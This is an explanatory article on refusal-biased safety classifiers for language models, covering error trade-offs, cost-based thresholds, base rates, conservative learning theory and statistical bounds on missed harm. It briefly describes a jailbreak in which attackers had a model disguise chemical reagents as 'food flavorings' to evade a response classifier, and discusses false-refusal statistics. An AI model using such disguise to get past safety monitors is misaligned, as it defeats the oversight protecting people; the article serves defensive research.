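# Classifiers That Err Toward Refusal: Guarantees, False Refusals and the Shape of Harmful Requests

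## Refusing classifiers and their two kinds of error

A refusing classifier is a program that checks the text passing between a user and a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and blocks whatever looks too likely to be harmful. It computes a score for the text, and if the score is above a fixed threshold, the user gets a refusal. It is also called a guardrail, guard model or safety filter. Developers install these programs because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to answer harmful requests despite its training to decline them.

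A refusing classifier can err by letting through a request for help with a nerve agent, or by turning away a student who wants to know why bleach and ammonia shouldn't be mixed. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* that missing a harmful request can expose the system to an attack, while a needless block mostly makes it less useful. Many developers therefore deliberately bias their classifiers toward refusal.

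### Request, response or exchange

The simplest place for a classifier is in front of the model, where it reads only the request. Blocking a request there wastes little compute, since the model has not yet written anything. But *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), an early test suite, warned that many prompts can draw either safe or unsafe responses, so a filter that reads only prompts may block conversations that would have stayed harmless.

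A response classifier reads the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the AI developer Anthropic that computes a new score at each token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once a score passes the threshold. Users can get around it by having the model disguise its output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the instruction. The paper proposes an exchange classifier, which scores the response together with the request. Some models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark covering 18 guard models, tests classifiers on that text too.

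Developers also chain classifiers, running one that needs little compute on every input and one that needs more only on suspicious cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, describes a chain with two thresholds. The first classifier decides the clear cases alone, and a language model checks those that score between the thresholds. A flag at the first stage is not yet a refusal, so the first threshold can be much lower than the last one.

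### From text to a point in space

A classifier must turn text into numbers before it can apply a threshold. Suppose, for simplicity, that it uses two numbers, one for how much a request concerns dangerous chemicals and one for how far it asks for practical steps. Each request is then a point on a plane, called the feature space. A question about the history of gas warfare scores high on the first number and low on the second, a bread recipe does the opposite, and a request for a synthesis route scores high on both. Training the classifier amounts to drawing a boundary in this space, with refusals on one side.

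Real feature spaces have far more axes. One of the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues use is a linear probe, which reads the activations, the numbers that the language model computes anyway while it writes. If x is the list of activations, the probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and computes

z = w·x + b, and score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The first formula multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results; the second squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. With 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the sizes in the paper's cost estimate, x has about 188,000 coordinates. The geometry is still that of the sheet of paper. The score equals a threshold t exactly where

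w·x + b = ln(t / (1 − t)),

which describes a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. Changing t changes only the right-hand side. Lowering the threshold therefore slides the boundary sideways without turning or bending it, and a further slab of requests falls on the refusal side, harmful and harmless alike. Classifiers built from whole language models can draw far more intricate boundaries around the original text, though the response classifier of Sharma and colleagues also ends in a linear layer of this sort.

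### Missed harm and false refusal

A missed harm is a harmful request that the classifier lets through, and a false refusal is a harmless request that it blocks. The corresponding rates are

missed-harm rate = P(score ≤ t, given that the request is harmful),

false-refusal rate = P(score > t, given that the request is harmless).

Each rate is a share of its own class, so neither depends on how common harmful requests are.

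These names avoid confusion, because papers differ on which class they call "positive" and which "negative". *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model, treats a harmful prompt as the positive case, so a missed harm is a false negative. Statisticians who work on medical screening often use the opposite convention. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) codes healthy people as 1 and diseased people as 0, so a diseased person classified as healthy is a false positive.

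Both rates also depend on the judgement of whoever labelled the test data. When the *GLiGuard* researchers read their model's false refusals, they found that a notable portion came from debatable labels, including prompts about lethal methods and covert poisoning that the benchmark had marked safe. Other prompts are ambiguous. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), which proposed the false refusal rate as a measure for language models in cybersecurity, gives the example of a request for help scanning a network's ports, which is routine work for an administrator but could also help an intruder. So a measured false-refusal rate of a few per cent may include some refusals that a reasonable person would defend.

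### The curve that the threshold traces

At the highest threshold, the classifier blocks nothing, so it misses all harmful requests and makes no false refusals. At the lowest, it blocks everything. Lowering the threshold can only turn allowed requests into refused ones, so the missed-harm rate never rises and the false-refusal rate never falls. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a trade-off curve, known in statistics as the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The pair of rates at the threshold in use is the classifier's operating point.

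A program that refused 30% of requests at random would miss 70% of the harmful ones and falsely refuse 30% of the rest, and its curve would be a straight diagonal. A useful classifier's curve bows away from that diagonal, toward the corner where both rates are zero. A block rate on harmful prompts therefore means little without the false refusal rate. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports tests of two text-only guard models on content inside images. The guards never received the images, so they blocked none of the 100 harmful inputs, 100 ordinary harmless inputs, or 100 harmless inputs chosen to look suspicious. On plain text, the same two guards blocked harmful inputs more often than ordinary harmless ones by 87 and 80 percentage points, but the gaps shrank to 22 and 71 points when the harmless inputs looked suspicious. The curve depends on the traffic as well as the classifier.

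Reducing one kind of error can sharply increase the other. In a comparison from the 2015 screening paper, a conventional method classified 30.8% of diseased cases as healthy and 15.0% of healthy cases as diseased. A method designed to keep the first error low reduced it to 3.8% but raised the second to 76.1%.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that most of the guard models it examined missed harmful content more often than they falsely refused harmless content. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, missed 50.0% of the harmful prompts in the ToxicChat collection and falsely refused 5.0% of the harmless ones. Newer models can be more balanced. In the prompt tests of *TRACE*, PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and falsely refused 9.11% of harmless ones. But similar error rates are weak evidence of a well-chosen threshold, because harmful and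 harmless prompts aren't equally common and the two kinds of error aren't equally serious.

Sharma and colleagues chose a point on the curve by capping false refusals and then looking for the thresholds that blocked the most jailbreaks. One of their caps allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Jawad and colleagues instead cap the missed-harm rate, require strong statistical evidence that the classifier stays under that cap, and only then let through as many harmless requests as they can. A one-sided guarantee is a proven ceiling on missed harm alone, whether false refusals are minimised second or left uncontrolled.

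### The threshold that costs imply

Another way to choose the threshold is to price the errors. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the classifier has to go on. Missing a harm costs H and a false refusal costs F, in any common unit, and correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing the request then costs pH on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p)F. Refusal is the cheaper choice when

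(1 − p)F < pH, that is, when p > F / (F + H).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general derivation. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. Much standard software also uses one half by default, which scikit-learn's documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes as most likely not optimal for a given task. If missing a harm is a thousand times worse than a false refusal (H = 1,000F), the threshold drops to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. At that threshold, a developer should refuse even some requests that are almost certainly innocent. Elkan makes the same point with a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

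H and F are differences, which is easy to get wrong. Elkan insists that all costs be measured from the same baseline, and shows that the cost table of a well-known loan dataset breaks this rule. H is therefore the extra damage from allowing a harmful request rather than refusing it. If the refused user can find the same instructions in a library, H is small, however frightening the subject. H also varies from case to case, as the loss from a fraudulent payment varies with its size, and the derivation doesn't require a single threshold for all requests. A developer could refuse questions about nerve agents at a far lower probability of harmfulness than questions about shoplifting.

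One objection is that nobody knows H. The 2015 screening paper notes that people may not agree on how bad each error is, and that it may not be morally acceptable to assign such values at all. That is a fair reason to cap the missed-harm rate directly, but a cap still trades missed harms against false refusals. A developer who refuses every request with at least a 1% probability of being harmful is acting as if a missed harm were 99 times as bad as a false refusal, even if nobody has stated that ratio.

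The other difficulty is technical. The rule needs real probabilities, and as *To do or not to do* (2021) stresses, scores that merely rank cases from less to more suspicious won't do. Among requests with p = 0.1%, one in a thousand should turn out to be harmful; statisticians call such probabilities calibrated. (Some papers on guard models also speak of calibrating a classifier when they mean setting its threshold to hit a target rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) takes care to separate the two senses.)

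Most existing guardrails only label text as safe or unsafe, according to Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) in *ProbGuard*. They trained a guard to estimate a probability instead. To get the target probability, they had the language model finish the opening of an answer 16 times and took the share of unsafe endings. In one of their tests, the guard's average squared error was 0.014, against 0.115 for the strongest rival. This is progress, but another model judged the endings, and the prompts came from safety datasets rather than ordinary traffic. Whether any guard can reliably tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01% is a harder question, and the decision depends on it when H = 1,000F.

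A classifier's probabilities need correcting if harmful requests are more common in its training data than in real traffic. Suppose half the training examples are harmful, but only one in 10,000 real requests is. Elkan proves how to make the correction, provided that the harmful requests in training resemble those in traffic, and likewise the harmless ones. The correction is simplest in odds. The odds of harm are 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 9,999 in traffic, so the correction divides every estimate of the odds by 9,999. A probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 9 to 9,999, or about 0.09%. With H = 1,000F, that is just below the threshold, so the cost rule lets the request through.

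On the training scale, the right threshold is about 0.91, which may seem backwards for a classifier supposed to err toward refusal. The severity of harm lowers the threshold and the rarity of harmful requests raises it, and here rarity has a slightly larger effect. If H were a million times F, the threshold would be about 0.01. How far a classifier should tilt toward refusal depends on both the ratio of H to F and the base rate (the share of traffic that is harmful).

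### When harmful requests are rare

The rarity of harmful requests also affects what share of blocked requests are harmful. In an illustrative set of one million requests, 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and falsely refuses 0.38% of the others. A second version catches just as many harmful requests but falsely refuses only 0.05% of the others.

| | 0.38% falsely refused | 0.05% falsely refused |
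|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 3,800 | about 500 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | about 2.4% | about 16% |

With the first version, 40 harmless users run into a refusal for every harmful request stopped.

The rates in the example are in a realistic range, but they don't describe any actual system. Sharma and colleagues measured the 95% on artificial jailbreak attempts. Their 0.38% is the increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that this increase was not statistically significant. The 0.05%, from Cunningham and colleagues, is the share of all queries refused, rightly or wrongly. The figure of 100 harmful requests in a million is an assumption.

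Although only 2.4% of the requests it blocks are harmful, the classifier is worth using if H = 1,000F. The 95 harms prevented are then worth 95,000F, which is 25 times the 3,800F lost to false refusals. The two would be equal at H = 40F. However, the 2.4% is an average over all blocked requests, while the cost rule applies to the least suspicious request that is still refused. A developer could find that blocking is worthwhile overall but not for the thousand least suspicious requests blocked.

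People mix up three quantities when they discuss such figures. The missed-harm rate here is 5 out of 100, or 5%. Missed harm as a share of all traffic is 5 in a million, or 0.0005%. This sounds far more impressive, but it is a poor measure of the classifier, because with the classifier switched off it would still be only 0.01%, and a developer could still announce that 99.99% of traffic was free of missed harm. Precision, the share of blocks that are correct, is 2.4%. If harmful requests became ten times as common, the same classifier at the same threshold would still have a missed-harm rate of 5%, but missed harm would rise to 0.005% of traffic and about 20% of blocks would be correct.

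Security engineers met this problem long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate is what limits a system for detecting computer break-ins, because real intrusions are so rare that even a tiny false alarm rate produces more false alarms than real detections. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example for defences against impersonation. If 1% of interactions are attacks, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and passes 99% of harmless interactions is right in 47.6% of its interventions. If attacks are ten times rarer, it has to pass 99.9% of harmless interactions to do about as well. The area under the trade-off curve, which is the usual summary of it, is the same at both base rates and so doesn't reflect this difference.

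That paper also cautions against assuming that benchmark error rates will hold in ordinary traffic. Test sets often contain deliberately difficult harmless requests, so a classifier may falsely refuse a smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary traffic. Because developers rarely know the base rate of harmful requests precisely, the paper recommends reporting the share of interventions that are correct over a plausible range of base rates.

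A one-sided guarantee does not establish how many false refusals are needed to keep missed harm under the ceiling, or whether that number is acceptable. The answers depend on H and F, the traffic, and how a refusal affects the person who receives it.

The difficulty also depends on the shape of the safe set, which is all the points in feature space that a classifier ought to allow. On the sheet of paper, the safe set was everything outside one corner, so a straight line could cut off that corner with few false refusals. Now suppose the harmful requests occupy a small region in the middle, with harmless requests all around. Any straight line that keeps the whole region on the refusal side also refuses the harmless requests on that side, and moving the line only changes how many. A curved boundary could follow the edge of the region, but the classifier would have to learn where that edge is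 from a limited number of examples. The harder of the two questions is whether a classifier can guarantee against missed harm with a safe set of this shape without refusing nearly everyone.

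## Conservative classifiers: allowing only what the evidence shows to be safe

People call three different classifier designs conservative: those with a low threshold, those that can decline to judge doubtful cases, and those that allow only requests that resemble known safe ones. They differ, for example, in how they handle a request written in an obscure cipher when no such request appeared in training. The request's point in feature space then lies far from every labelled example.

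A linear classifier gives the point a score anyway, because a flat boundary divides the whole space, including regions with no data. If the point lies far out on the harmless side, its score may be 0.001. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 then blocks many more ordinary requests but still lets the cipher through.

A classifier that can abstain has a third answer, "unsure". The simplest way to build one is to have it abstain whenever the score is close to the threshold. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama, 2020) describes this method as surprisingly effective with modern neural networks. This method wouldn't stop the cipher, whose score is far from the threshold. If the system refuses every request marked "unsure", abstaining is just another way to refuse. Abstaining is useful in its own right when a person or a slower model can examine the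 doubtful cases, as in the two-threshold chain on Google's models.

The remaining design draws a small region around the known safe examples and refuses everything outside it, so it refuses the cipher even if the developer never thought of ciphers. A conservative classifier in this strict sense allows a request only if the request belongs to every candidate safe set that fits the evidence.

### The burrito problem

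Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, described this idea informally in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*. He starts with a guessing game in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to some category and 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simple rule "all odd numbers" fits, but it also admits −1 and 9^999, which are unlike any of the examples. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and admits far less, and "all prime numbers between 3 and 19" admits less still. The most conservative rule is "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", but it is no longer simple and never accepts anything new.

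Yudkowsky then imagines asking a powerful AI system to make a burrito that is safe to eat, after showing it five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may not exclude poisonous burritos. The trainers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a bad example, but the system might still not learn to avoid other poisons, such as ricin or radioactive iodine. A conservative rule would be broad enough to permit a sixth burrito but narrow enough to exclude poisons that nobody listed. The trainers would only need good examples that happen not to be poisonous.

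Developers of classifiers that refuse harmful requests have the same problem with jailbreaks, since a list of known attacks doesn't cover new ones. But Yudkowsky warns that a simple, conservative rule might still admit a few dangerous cases, and that a powerful system searching for an extreme case could find them.

A commenter on the page asked whether a conservative concept is just a classifier that avoids false positives, which here means missed harms. A further comment proposed a formula for training one, with a penalty 100 times larger for false positives than for false negatives, plus a penalty for complexity. If there was more to the idea, according to that comment, it was probably the detection of ambiguity. Yudkowsky replied to the original question that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, so the description doesn't explain how to do it. The training examples may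 be ambiguous in ways that nobody has noticed. They then don't contain enough information to find the intended boundary, so the system has to stay very close to the examples labelled as good.

The guessing game supports his objection to the proposed formula. "All odd numbers" classifies all seven examples correctly, so its false-positive penalty is zero, even when multiplied by 100. Whatever the multiplier, it remains the simplest rule without errors until someone supplies an example that it gets wrong.

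The comment's point about ambiguity is harder to answer. It refers to "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, a framework that Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in *Knows What It Knows*. For each new case, a KWIK learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know", which it may do only a limited number of times. Suppose the only candidate rules are "all odd numbers" and "all odd numbers between 3 and 19". Both accept 7, so the learner accepts it. Only the first accepts 21, so the learner answers "I don't know". If "I don't know" leads to a refusal, the learner accepts exactly the numbers that all the candidates accept, which is the conservative concept. The commenter is therefore right that the two ideas are equivalent for a fixed list of candidates. The practical difference is that a KWIK learner sees the correct answer after answering "I don't know" and can use it next time.

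*Open-Category Classification*, a later blog post, proposes adding a penalty to the training formula that grows with the volume of space a classifier assigns to known categories. The rule "all odd numbers" would then be penalised for all the numbers it admits without evidence. The post reports no experiments, and volume is hard to measure in a space with thousands of dimensions. A reader also pointed out that if the penalty were multiplied by the error term, a classifier could get a perfect score by marking everything as unknown.

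Christiano (2016), a researcher on AI alignment, objected to the burrito proposal on different grounds. He thought a system was unlikely to generalise "burrito" as intended from examples alone. He argued that if some process could judge any burrito, given enough time, a system rewarded by that judge would already have reason to stick to things that are definitely burritos, so nobody would need to build in conservatism. Yudkowsky doubted that such a judge could withstand manipulation or recognise poisons unknown to its builders. Christiano replied that the judge might need to check only 1% of cases, so it could use 50 times the resources of the system it was judging.

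Classifiers that refuse requests are closer to Christiano's case, because their developers can use human labellers and large models with a written policy as judges. But a judge can correct a classifier only on the requests the judge sees, and a proof would have to cover all the others too.

### The smallest region that contains the safe examples

Such a proof exists if the developer fixes in advance a family of candidate safe sets, which learning theorists call a concept class. The procedure has three steps.

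1. Choose a concept class, such as all boxes in feature space.
2. Collect examples of safe requests.
3. Allow exactly those requests that lie in every member of the class containing all the examples.

The allowed region is therefore the intersection of all the candidates that fit. If the true safe set is in the class and the labels are right, this classifier never allows a harmful request:

- The true safe set contains all the safe examples, so it is one of the sets in the intersection.
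- An intersection lies inside each of its sets, so every allowed request is in the true safe set.

This argument doesn't use probabilities, so it holds for any number of examples and for requests that an attacker picks on purpose. The procedure also doesn't need harmful examples, because under the two assumptions the region already excludes them. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), which calls the procedure the closure algorithm, notes that negative examples don't affect the result.

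Boxes make the procedure easy. Suppose the two numbers for each request run from 0 to 1, and the safe examples are at (0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.7). The smallest box containing them runs from 0.2 to 0.5 on the first axis and from 0.1 to 0.9 on the second. The classifier allows a new request at (0.4, 0.5), although none of the examples is there, and refuses one at (0.6, 0.5). In any number of dimensions, the classifier only has to store the lowest and highest value on each axis.

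### How many safe examples a box needs

The proof does not limit false refusals. After one example the box is a single point, and the classifier refuses almost everyone. A short calculation gives the number of examples it needs to keep the false-refusal rate below a chosen limit ε with confidence 1 − δ.

A box in d dimensions has 2d sides. Just inside each side of the true safe box, we can mark off a strip wide enough to hold a share ε/(2d) of harmless requests. If at least one example falls in each strip, the learned box reaches into all of them. Any harmless request it refuses then lies in one of the strips, which together hold at most a share ε of harmless requests.

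The chance that m independent examples all miss a given strip is (1 − ε/(2d))^m, which is at most e^(−mε/(2d)). There are 2d strips, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 2d·e^(−mε/(2d)). This is no greater than δ if

m ≥ (2d/ε) · ln(2d/δ).

With ε = δ = 0.05, about 350 examples are enough in two dimensions and about 33,000 in 100.

That many examples are enough, but a developer may need fewer. Suppose the d numbers vary independently. On each axis, a new harmless request is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks among itself and the m examples, so it falls below or above all the examples with probability 2/(m + 1). The classifier allows the request only if it falls within the examples' range on all d axes, so the average false-refusal rate is 1 − ((m − 1)/(m + 1))^d.

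| Numbers per request | Safe examples that suffice (ε = δ = 0.05) | Average false-refusal rate after 350 examples, if the numbers are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 350 | 1.1% |
| 10 | about 2,400 | 5.6% |
| 100 | about 33,000 | 44% |
| 188,000 | about 119 million | practically 100% |

The last row has 188,000 coordinates, as many as the linear probe in Anthropic's cost estimate. With that many, even a harmless request is almost certain to be extreme on at least one of them. Real activations aren't independent, which lowers that chance. If one coordinate determined all the others, the whole set would behave like a single coordinate.

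A false-refusal rate of 5% is also far too high for most products. Anthropic's researchers set themselves a limit of half a percentage point on extra refusals. At that rate, the formula requires about 330,000 safe examples in 100 dimensions.

### Which classes have a smallest region

Boxes work well partly because the intersection of two overlapping boxes is another box. A class is closed under intersection if the overlap of any two of its members is also a member. Such a class has a smallest member that contains all the examples. *PAC Learning with Improvements* lists other classes with this property, including flat subspaces and k-CNF formulas. A k-CNF formula is a list of conditions that must all hold, each satisfied by any one of at most k alternatives.

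Closure under intersection doesn't guarantee few false refusals. Convex regions, which have no dents or holes, have this property too. Suppose the harmless requests all lie on a circle. The smallest convex region around the examples seen so far is a polygon with its corners on the circle, and the next harmless request almost certainly falls outside it. The classifier would therefore refuse nearly every new harmless request, however many examples it had seen.

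The class of convex regions is too large. Learning theorists measure the size of a class by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can divide in every possible way. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because an interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. Boxes in d dimensions have VC dimension 2d. Convex regions can pick out any subset of any number of points on a circle, so their VC dimension is infinite.

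If a class is closed under intersection and has a finite VC dimension v, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to

(v + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proved that the closure algorithm achieves this rate for every such class, and that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. For boxes, the rate grows in proportion to d, so the logarithm of d in the earlier formula is an artifact of the simple proof.

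Natarajan (1989), in *Some Results on Learning*, showed that closure is also necessary in a certain sense. He studied learners that see only positive examples and must output a set lying inside the true one, a requirement he called "conservative". Suppose the candidate safe sets are school chemistry and cooking, which overlap in questions about baking powder, and the overlap isn't itself a candidate. If every example is about baking powder, the learner can't tell which candidate is the true one. Its answer must lie inside both sets to be safe either way, and must cover nearly all the baking-powder questions to keep false refusals low. If the limit on false refusals is strict enough, only the overlap meets both requirements, but the learner isn't allowed to output it because it isn't a candidate.

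That argument depends on a rule that the answer must come from the class, which a developer doesn't have to follow. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) credits Shvaytser and later Kivinen, in *Learning Reliably and with One-Sided Error* (1995), with working out what is learnable without the rule. The proof that no harmful request gets through doesn't use closure, but without closure the intersection can be so small that the classifier refuses almost everything.

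Sharma and Sun (2025) state the condition more generally in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*. They study applicants who can improve to pass a test, such as students who study harder to reach an admission score, but they build on results about one-sided error. They cite a theorem about learners that see both positive and negative examples and must choose a classifier from a given class. Such a learner can avoid false positives entirely if and only if the class has finite VC dimension and is "minimally consistent", which means that whenever some member of the class fits a set of labelled examples, there is a smallest member that fits.

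Their example of a class that is minimally consistent but not closed has only two possible requests, exactly one of which is safe. A single label shows which one, so a harmful example is as useful here as a safe one. The difference from Natarajan's condition is slight, because his definition of closure adds the empty set to the class, which makes the two-request class closed too.

### Learning from refusals

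The same rule works for a classifier that learns while in use. In *Adapting to the Shifting Intent of Search Queries*, Syed, Slivkins and Mishra (2010) wanted to detect when people start to mean something new by a search term, as when "independence day" became the title of a film. A missed change was a serious error for them, while a false alarm could be checked and corrected. Their "safe classifier" therefore predicts no change only if every candidate classifier that fits the past corrections predicts the same.

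For a refusing classifier, this would mean somebody reviews the refused requests and adds the harmless ones to the safe examples. Suppose the true safe set is a box in d dimensions, each coordinate runs from −1 to 1, and no harmful request lies within a distance δ of the box (this δ is a distance, not a probability). The classifier can then allow everything within δ of the smallest box around its examples. A falsely refused request must lie more than δ outside this smaller box, so adding it to the examples lengthens the box by more than δ along at least one axis. The box can't grow longer than 2 along any axis, so there can be only about 2d/δ false refusals in total. With 100 dimensions and a distance of 0.1, that is about 2,000, whatever order the requests arrive in.

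Two additional assumptions are that a gap separates safe requests from harmful ones and that the reviewer makes no mistakes. The shape of the region also greatly affects the bound. For flat boundaries, which aren't closed under intersection, the bound of Syed and colleagues is (1 + 1/δ)^d. With the same 100 dimensions and distance, this bound has 105 digits, and they report that exponential growth is unavoidable.

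### When some labels are wrong

A single harmful request labelled as safe can break the guarantee. The smallest box must expand to include it, so the classifier also allows everything between the old box and the new point. GLiGuard's developers found such labelling errors in a benchmark.

More data makes this worse, because the box can only grow. If one safe label in 100,000 is wrong, the 33,000 examples that suffice in 100 dimensions have about a 28% chance of including at least one wrong label. To be 95% sure of having none, the developer would need an error rate of about 1.5 in a million.

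Reliable learning is the version for imperfect labels. Kanade and Thaler (2014), in *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, use a framework from earlier work by Kalai and colleagues that doesn't assume correct labels or a true set in the class. If "positive" means safe, the learner must with high probability find a classifier for which

P(allowed and harmful) ≤ ε,

P(refused and harmless) ≤ opt + ε.

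The number opt is the smallest share of requests that a classifier in the class can falsely refuse while never allowing a request labelled harmful. So the learner may allow a few harmful requests, but its share of false refusals must be at most slightly above opt.

This definition is weaker for refusing classifiers partly because its first probability is a share of all traffic, so it is tiny whenever harmful requests are rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, ensuring that the classifier misses at most 5% of them requires ε = 0.000005, or training data in which harmful requests are much more common.

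The other weakness is that opt can become a worthless standard when some labels are wrong. If a few harmless requests of every kind have been marked as harmful by mistake, any classifier that never allows a request labelled harmful may have to refuse almost everything. The theorems of reliable learning still hold, but they guarantee only that the learned classifier comes close to the best of these classifiers, which may itself refuse almost everything.

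Kanade and Thaler also describe fully reliable learning, a three-way version that combines two one-sided classifiers. One is trained to make almost no mistakes when it allows a request, and the other to make almost none when it refuses. The system follows the classifiers when they agree and answers "unknown" when they don't.

Gangrade and colleagues turned a similar idea into a practical training method called one-sided prediction. For each answer, the learner looks for the largest region in which wrong uses of that answer make up at most a share ε, again of all requests. For "allow", this means allowing as much as possible while keeping missed harm within that limit. The closure algorithm instead looks for the smallest region that contains the safe examples.

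Such a method can allow fewer requests when harmful and harmless ones overlap more. Gangrade and colleagues give a toy example in which each case is a number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x is also the probability that the case has one of the two labels. If that label is "harmless", half of all requests are harmful. To keep the harmful requests it allows to at most 1% of all requests, the classifier must refuse every request with x below about 0.86. It then misses 2% of the harmful requests and refuses 74% of the harmless ones. More data wouldn't reduce these false refusals, because the calculation already assumes that every probability is known exactly.

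On three image datasets, their method left fewer cases unanswered than competing methods when the permitted error was low. But its theoretical guarantee is approximate, because with a finite sample the error can exceed ε by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. The closure algorithm, by contrast, allows no harm as long as its assumptions hold.

### Whether there are enough examples, and whether the class is right

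Having too few safe examples makes the classifier refuse more, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee on missed harm. The calculation for boxes assumes that the examples are a random sample of the harmless requests the classifier will receive. It doesn't apply if the examples come from English-speaking testers and the users write in forty languages. Even with a perfect sample, ε is an average, so a classifier with a false-refusal rate of 5% could refuse every harmless request in a language that accounts for 5% of the traffic.

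The assumption that the true safe set is in the class is the weakest of the three. On the sheet of paper with axes for dangerous chemicals and practical steps, a question about the history of gas warfare might be at (0.9, 0.2) and a bread recipe at (0.2, 0.9). Both are correctly labeled safe. The smallest box around them runs from 0.2 to 0.9 on both axes, so it also contains a request for a synthesis route at (0.8, 0.8). The proof fails because the true safe set, which is everything outside one corner, isn't a box.

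KWIK learning has the same limitation. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) point out in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* that the standard framework covers only learners that can represent the truth without error, and they study a relaxed version.

A larger class is more likely to contain the true safe set, but it can also contain more candidates that fit the examples, so their intersection shrinks or stays the same. If the class contains every possible set, it certainly contains the true one, but the classifier allows only exact copies of its examples. Sharma and Sun show that such memorisation can succeed in their setting, where a rejected applicant can improve until they match an approved one. A harmless user who has been refused benefits only if they can find a wording that matches one of the examples.

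Using fewer coordinates reduces the number of examples needed, but it can put a harmful request and a harmless one at the same point. No region can then separate them, so no class contains the true safe set.

The whole proof depends on the assumption that the safe region is a box. A developer needs harmful examples to test this assumption, even though the algorithm never uses them. Safe examples alone can't show that the assumption is wrong, because any finite set of them fits inside some box, but a single correctly labelled harmful request inside the learned region can.

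## Bounds on missed harm estimated from labelled examples

A developer who doesn't know the shape of the safe set can still run a finished classifier on harmful requests it has never seen and count how many it lets through. The count supports a weaker guarantee than the closure algorithm's, of the form

P(missed-harm rate ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here α is the ceiling on missed harm that the developer chooses, and 1 − δ is the confidence level, often 95%. Unlike the closure algorithm's guarantee, this one permits some misses and has a small chance of failing. If many developers followed the same procedure with their own samples, up to a share δ of them could end up with a classifier above the ceiling.

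In exchange, the classifier can be of any kind, including a linear probe, a language model with a written policy or a list of banned words. The calculation uses only the number of misses. But unlike the closure algorithm, it needs harmful examples.

### How many harmful examples a bound needs

Suppose a classifier really misses 1% of harmful requests. The chance that it misses none of 300 independent ones is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So a developer who sees no misses among 300 can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, n harmful examples without a miss support the ceiling α if

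n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, this is close to 3/α. A few misses raise the number considerably.

| Ceiling (95% confidence) | Harmful examples needed with no misses | With one miss | With ten misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | about 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 17,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 170,000 |

Ten misses in 1,700 is an observed rate of 0.6%, and the gap between 0.6% and 1% is the allowance for luck.

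The entries with misses come from the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. If a classifier misses k of m harmful examples, the bound is the rate u at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ C(m, i) · u^i · (1 − u)^(m − i) = δ, summed over i from 0 to k.

C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of m. The bound uses the binomial distribution itself, so it works for small counts, unlike the familiar "plus or minus" margin of error, which shrinks to zero when there are no misses.

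Harmful examples are hard to collect in these numbers. If one real request in 10,000 is harmful, somebody would have to read about 300 million requests to find the 30,000 harmful ones needed for a ceiling of 0.01%. Developers therefore tend to write harmful requests themselves or generate them with a model, and the bound then applies to those requests rather than to real ones.

### Choosing the threshold

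So far the classifier was given. A developer who can still move the threshold has an optimisation problem, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson problem after the founders of hypothesis testing:

minimise the false-refusal rate, subject to missed-harm rate ≤ α.

*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) applied this approach to text classification and includes an example that is easy to restate in terms of requests. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of harmful requests follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and harmless requests are twice as common. The threshold with the fewest errors overall is about 1.35, and it misses 25.7% of harmful requests. Keeping missed harm to 5% requires lowering the threshold to about 0.35, which raises false refusals from 9% to 36%.

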